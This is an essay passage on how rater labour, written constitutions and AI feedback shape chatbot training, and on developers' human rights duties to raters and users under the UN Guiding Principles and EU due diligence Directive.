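Since then, developers have moved some decisions about values from raters to written principles. *Constitutional AI* (2022) introduced a method in which people still rated answers for helpfulness, but a model rated them for harmlessness using principles written by Anthropic's researchers. In the lock-picking example, people would still judge which explanation was clearer, while a model would apply a written rule to determine whether explaining was acceptable.

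*From Bias to Positionality* (2026) reports that developers increasingly set out intended behaviour in a specification, such as the constitution for Anthropic's Claude. A detailed specification gives the developer more direct control because it settles many cases in advance, whereas a rater told to avoid harm has to decide what harm means.

Pretraining still matters here, because a model has to interpret the principles. Coyne points out that it draws on its pretraining text when it decides whether an answer counts as harmful. Raters can also have an indirect influence if the model that gives the feedback was earlier trained on human ratings.

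Ali and colleagues worry that fixed principles bypass human disagreement and may impose a narrow set of values. Their concern is fair, but the older method was hardly democratic. The 20 or so people who produced most of Anthropic's early data did not represent the public, and nobody could read their standards the way they can read a published constitution. Publication lets people criticise a company's choices but gives them no power over the result.

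A developer could give them some power by letting a representative group write the principles, as in Collective Constitutional AI. On Coyne's account, the group would have real authority only if the developer had agreed to follow its decisions. A company that surveys the public and then picks the suggestions it likes is collecting evidence without giving the public that authority.

Raters' own values probably now have little direct influence on rules about refusals and dangerous requests, at least where a developer uses detailed principles and AI feedback. They probably have more influence on tone, what counts as a thorough answer, and specialised subjects where experts write the rubrics. Raters can also check whether the finished model does what its specification requires, and according to *From Bias to Positionality*, models commonly fail to follow their constitutions.

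## Does the effect on models add to the duty to treat raters well?

The possible effect on models adds little to the duty to pay raters properly, because a company has that duty whatever happens to its product. It adds more to the case for sound instructions and enough time, because poor instructions or too little time can harm users as well as workers. Sometimes improving the model conflicts with raters' interests, for example if monitoring a rater by camera in their bedroom makes the labels more accurate.

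### The argument through users

Spelled out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Poor conditions or instructions make the training data worse.
2. Worse data makes models that harm users.
3. A company must prevent its models from harming users.
4. So it must improve raters' conditions and instructions, for users' sake.

There is good evidence that unclear instructions make training data worse, mixed evidence that low pay does, and only indirect evidence that short deadlines and distress do.

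The UN Guiding Principles support the premise about companies' duties. Principle 13 covers harm linked to a company's "operations, products or services", and the United Nations guide includes customers among the people whose rights a company can affect. But the harm has to be to someone's rights. A dull cover letter from a chatbot only disappoints the user, but a chatbot that talks someone out of taking heart medication may damage their health.

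The weakest premise is that worse data leads to models that harm users. Wrong labels make models perform worse in experiments, but to hurt someone, an error has to get through the developer's filters, influence the reward model, go undetected in the tests before release and then affect an answer that matters to a person's health or liberty. Nobody has traced an error through all these steps. Such harm is most plausible where raters make the same mistake and the answers are hard to check, as with medical advice.

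Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. Suppose a medical chatbot gives 40 dangerous answers per million, and the developer has $100,000 to spend, the amount needed to raise the raters in the invented 80-cent contract to a living income. If better pay would prevent 5 of the 40 dangerous answers and hiring doctors to test the model would prevent 20, the developer should hire the doctors for users' sake, and the raters would still earn $2.40 an hour.

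On this argument, the developer owes the duty to its users, so raters benefit only if treating them better is a good way to protect users.

The argument still has some force, because the UN guide calls severity "the predominant factor" in human rights risk and gives probability a smaller role. A developer should therefore investigate a link that could endanger users' lives, even though nobody has proved it. It should also give higher priority to a time limit that underpays 2,000 raters if that limit may also let dangerous advice through. Under the Directive, companies rank harms by likelihood as well as severity, so an unproven link counts for less there.

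### Does good treatment pay for itself?

A different argument is that treating data workers well serves the company's own interest. The Partnership on AI's *AI and Human Rights* calls neglect of their conditions "also a technical and business risk", because unfair treatment undermines the quality and safety of AI systems. Runyon's *Human Layer of AI* (2025) likewise argues that stress and burnout directly affect data quality. Neither gives data to support these claims. Both also argue for protecting workers on human rights grounds.

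In the invented contract, paying a living income raises the price of a comparison from 80 cents to $1, or by 25%. If random errors reverse a share e of the choices, the information in each comparison is proportional to (1 − 2e)². The pay rise therefore covers its own cost only if (1 − 2e)² also grows by at least 25%. If 20% of choices are reversed before the rise, it has to grow from 0.36 to 0.45, which means reducing the errors to about 16.5%. That seems possible, but the experiments on pay don't give much reason to count on it.

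Now suppose that the raters are careful people who reverse only 5% of their choices despite the low pay. The number is already 0.81 and can't exceed 1, so even perfect work would add only 23%. The business case is therefore weakest for the most conscientious raters. (This calculation leaves out savings from lower staff turnover or fewer lawsuits, which might be large enough to change the result.)

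A company that raises pay only to improve its labels has a reason to cut pay again if the labels don't improve. The business case may help persuade a finance department, but it is a poor way to decide what a company owes its raters.

### Why the UN ranks harm by its severity to people

Raters have rights to decent pay, health and privacy, and companies should respect those rights whether or not doing so improves the labels. According to the United Nations commentary on Principle 17, a company may include human rights in its ordinary risk management only if it looks beyond the risks to itself.

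Ranking risks by harm to the business and ranking them by severity to people can produce opposite priorities. Suppose a developer is worried about a leak that would reveal its product plans and cost it $50 million. It also has 40 people labelling images of child abuse without counselling. If all 40 became ill and each won $50,000 in court, the developer would lose $2 million, and in practice few would sue. The leak therefore comes first as a business risk, but the labellers come first when risks are ranked by severity to people, because their illness may be permanent while the leak mainly costs the company money.

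A company that ranks human rights risks by the risk to its business gives the least protection to the people least able to damage it, such as freelancers who have signed confidentiality agreements and don't know who the client is. The UN guide accepts that risks to people and risks to companies are increasingly related, since harm to people can cause a scandal that damages the company, but only if somebody finds out.

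### When better data and workers' rights conflict

According to the commentary on Principle 11, which Shift publishes online, good that a company does elsewhere "does not offset a failure to respect human rights". A developer therefore can't excuse harm to its raters by pointing to a safer chatbot. The benefit to users can still matter in some of these conflicts, because some rights, such as privacy, can be limited for a legitimate purpose if the limits go no further than necessary.

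Suppose a webcam feed would cut raters' error rate from 10% to 8%, while hidden test questions would cut it to 9%. By the same formula, the developer could use the test questions and make up the difference by buying about 5% more comparisons, so it would have no good reason to film people at home. Some monitoring might be justified if the labels were used to detect child abuse and no other check worked, but recording the task window during paid work would be much easier to defend than recording the room.

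Disturbing content is a harder case, because the work that injures raters can make the model safer. A filter for images of child abuse needs labelled examples. If only the effect on users mattered, the developer should have raters label as many images as the filter can use. Raters' rights require the developer to achieve the same protection with less exposure, for instance by reusing existing labels and letting people switch tasks without losing income.

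Time limits on exposure mean that more people are exposed. If 40 people each spend six hours a day on such images, a two-hour limit means that the same work takes 120 people. The limit reduces the total harm if harm grows faster than the hours, so that six hours is more than three times as bad as two. If harm is proportional to the hours, the limit spreads the same total over more people. A developer should find out which is closer to the truth before relying on a time limit alone.

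In the easiest case, better pay does not change the labels. Neither the users nor the company gains from it, but the raters still need $4 an hour to live on. A developer that pays too little for any supplier to pay raters that much would still contribute to their underpayment.

Replacing raters with AI feedback can end the harm to them, but it also ends their job. If a model took over all 500,000 comparisons in the invented contract, the raters would lose 62,500 hours of work and $150,000 in earnings. A company doesn't generally violate anyone's rights by no longer needing a service, and raters who label images of child abuse may be relieved to lose the work. But automation doesn't help raters who were paid too little for ordinary comparisons, because they lose that income as well.

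The United Nations commentary recommends assessing human rights effects before major changes to a business, and replacing a large group of raters should count as one. The Directive's rules on reducing the effects of a suspension apply only when a company suspends a supplier over harm it couldn't otherwise fix, so they don't cover a developer that automates to save money. To treat the raters decently, the developer would follow Runyon's advice on ending supplier relationships, giving notice and support for the transition. It would still owe a remedy for any past underpayment to which it had contributed.

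### Should rater instructions undergo due diligence?

Developers should assess the human rights impact of their rater instructions, at least where the instructions could affect users' rights. A developer writes or approves these instructions, so their effects come from its own activities. If it tells raters to favour reassuring answers and the chatbot then reassures someone with symptoms of a stroke, the developer has at least contributed to the harm. Principle 18 recommends an assessment before a product launch or a policy change, and new rater instructions can have as much effect as either.

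*Implementing human rights due diligence*, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's summary of a working paper on AI, includes a proposal for "human rights by design". Companies would add concerns such as non-discrimination and freedom of expression to the design checks they already carry out for privacy.

A developer could apply due diligence to rater instructions by first identifying the subjects on which a bad answer could harm someone's rights, such as self-harm or medical treatment. Raters and people with experience of those subjects would try the draft instructions on difficult examples. The developer would then train one small model on ratings made under the old instructions and another on ratings made under the new ones, and compare their answers. After release, it would check whether users' complaints can be traced to a particular instruction, and it would give raters a safe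 way to report any instruction that seems dangerous.

The same review could protect the raters. A rater who must apply 40 pages of guidelines and check an answer's sources probably can't do it in three minutes, so the instructions affect both her hourly pay and the quality of her judgement. According to the Partnership on AI, one practical obstacle is that different teams make the decisions that affect data workers. Researchers may lengthen the instructions without knowing that the purchasing department has fixed the time per task. A joint review would bring those decisions together, and it is probably the most useful result of considering raters and users at once.

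Developers revise instructions often, and a full review of every edit would delay urgent corrections. It seems reasonable to require a full review only for changes that affect subjects such as health, discrimination or refusals, and to review emergency fixes after they take effect.

Not every controversial instruction threatens a right. The instruction about "woke ideology" in xAI's training material might slant a chatbot's political answers, but that doesn't by itself prevent anyone from holding or expressing an opinion. An instruction that led the chatbot to recommend lower salaries to women would much more clearly threaten a right. Written principles for AI feedback need the same review because they serve the same purpose as rater instructions.

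### Does the Directive cover harm to users?

Under the UN Principles, harm from using a chatbot counts as much as harm from making it. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1760* (2024) is narrower, covering a company's downstream business partners only for the "distribution, transport and storage" of a product. A patient who follows a chatbot's dangerous advice isn't a business partner and isn't distributing, transporting or storing the product.

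This limit was a political choice. FIDH, an international human rights federation, observed that neither the Parliament's nor the Council's negotiating text explicitly mentioned product use. Allison-Hope and Pielemeier (2025), in *The Most Important Piece of Tech Regulation You’ve Never Heard Of*, explain the limit as a compromise for European manufacturers, who feared liability for what other firms did.

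They also argue that the limit doesn't exclude harm to users. The Directive covers a company's "own operations" as well as its chain of activities, and the short downstream list limits only which of its business partners' activities are covered. The Directive doesn't define "own operations", but a developer that designs and trains a chatbot is clearly doing its own work.

Other parts of the Directive support this reading. The measures it requires include changes to a company's "design" practices, and its definition of stakeholders includes individuals directly affected by the company's products. The European Commission's July 2024 *Directive on Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Frequently asked questions* explains that companies must identify harm from the use of their products where that harm is linked to their own operations. BSR reads the law similarly and gives the example of a company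 designing an AI system to address the risk of biased results.

A developer could reply that the Commission's answers don't bind a court and predate Omnibus I. The introductory text to Omnibus I suggests that both the Directive and product safety law can apply to a model's dangerous answers. It places product safety law outside the Directive, so the developer might argue that only that law applies, but the same paragraph describes due diligence as a complement to such laws.

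The developer's better argument is that the downstream limit would achieve very little if "own operations" included everything people do with a product. The most sensible boundary is to include only harm that comes from the company's own decisions. If the developer tells raters to reward confident answers and the chatbot confidently gives a patient the wrong dose, the harm comes partly from how the developer trained it. If a bank deliberately uses the model to reject applicants from one ethnic group, the harm comes from the bank's decision, and the bank isn't distributing, transporting or storing anything for the developer.

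| Harm | UN Guiding Principles | The Directive |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier underpays raters | Covered | Very probably covered, as part of the upstream chain |
| The developer's instructions or design harm users | Covered | Probably covered, as part of its own operations |
| A business customer misuses the model | Covered if linked to the developer's product | Mostly not covered |

The European Commission could clarify "own operations" in the guidelines it must issue by July 2027. Until then, a union would take an unnecessary risk by basing a pay claim on users' safety, because it would have to defend a disputed reading of the Directive and prove that low pay had made the chatbot dangerous. It would not have to do either if it argued that raters can't live on $2.40 an hour.
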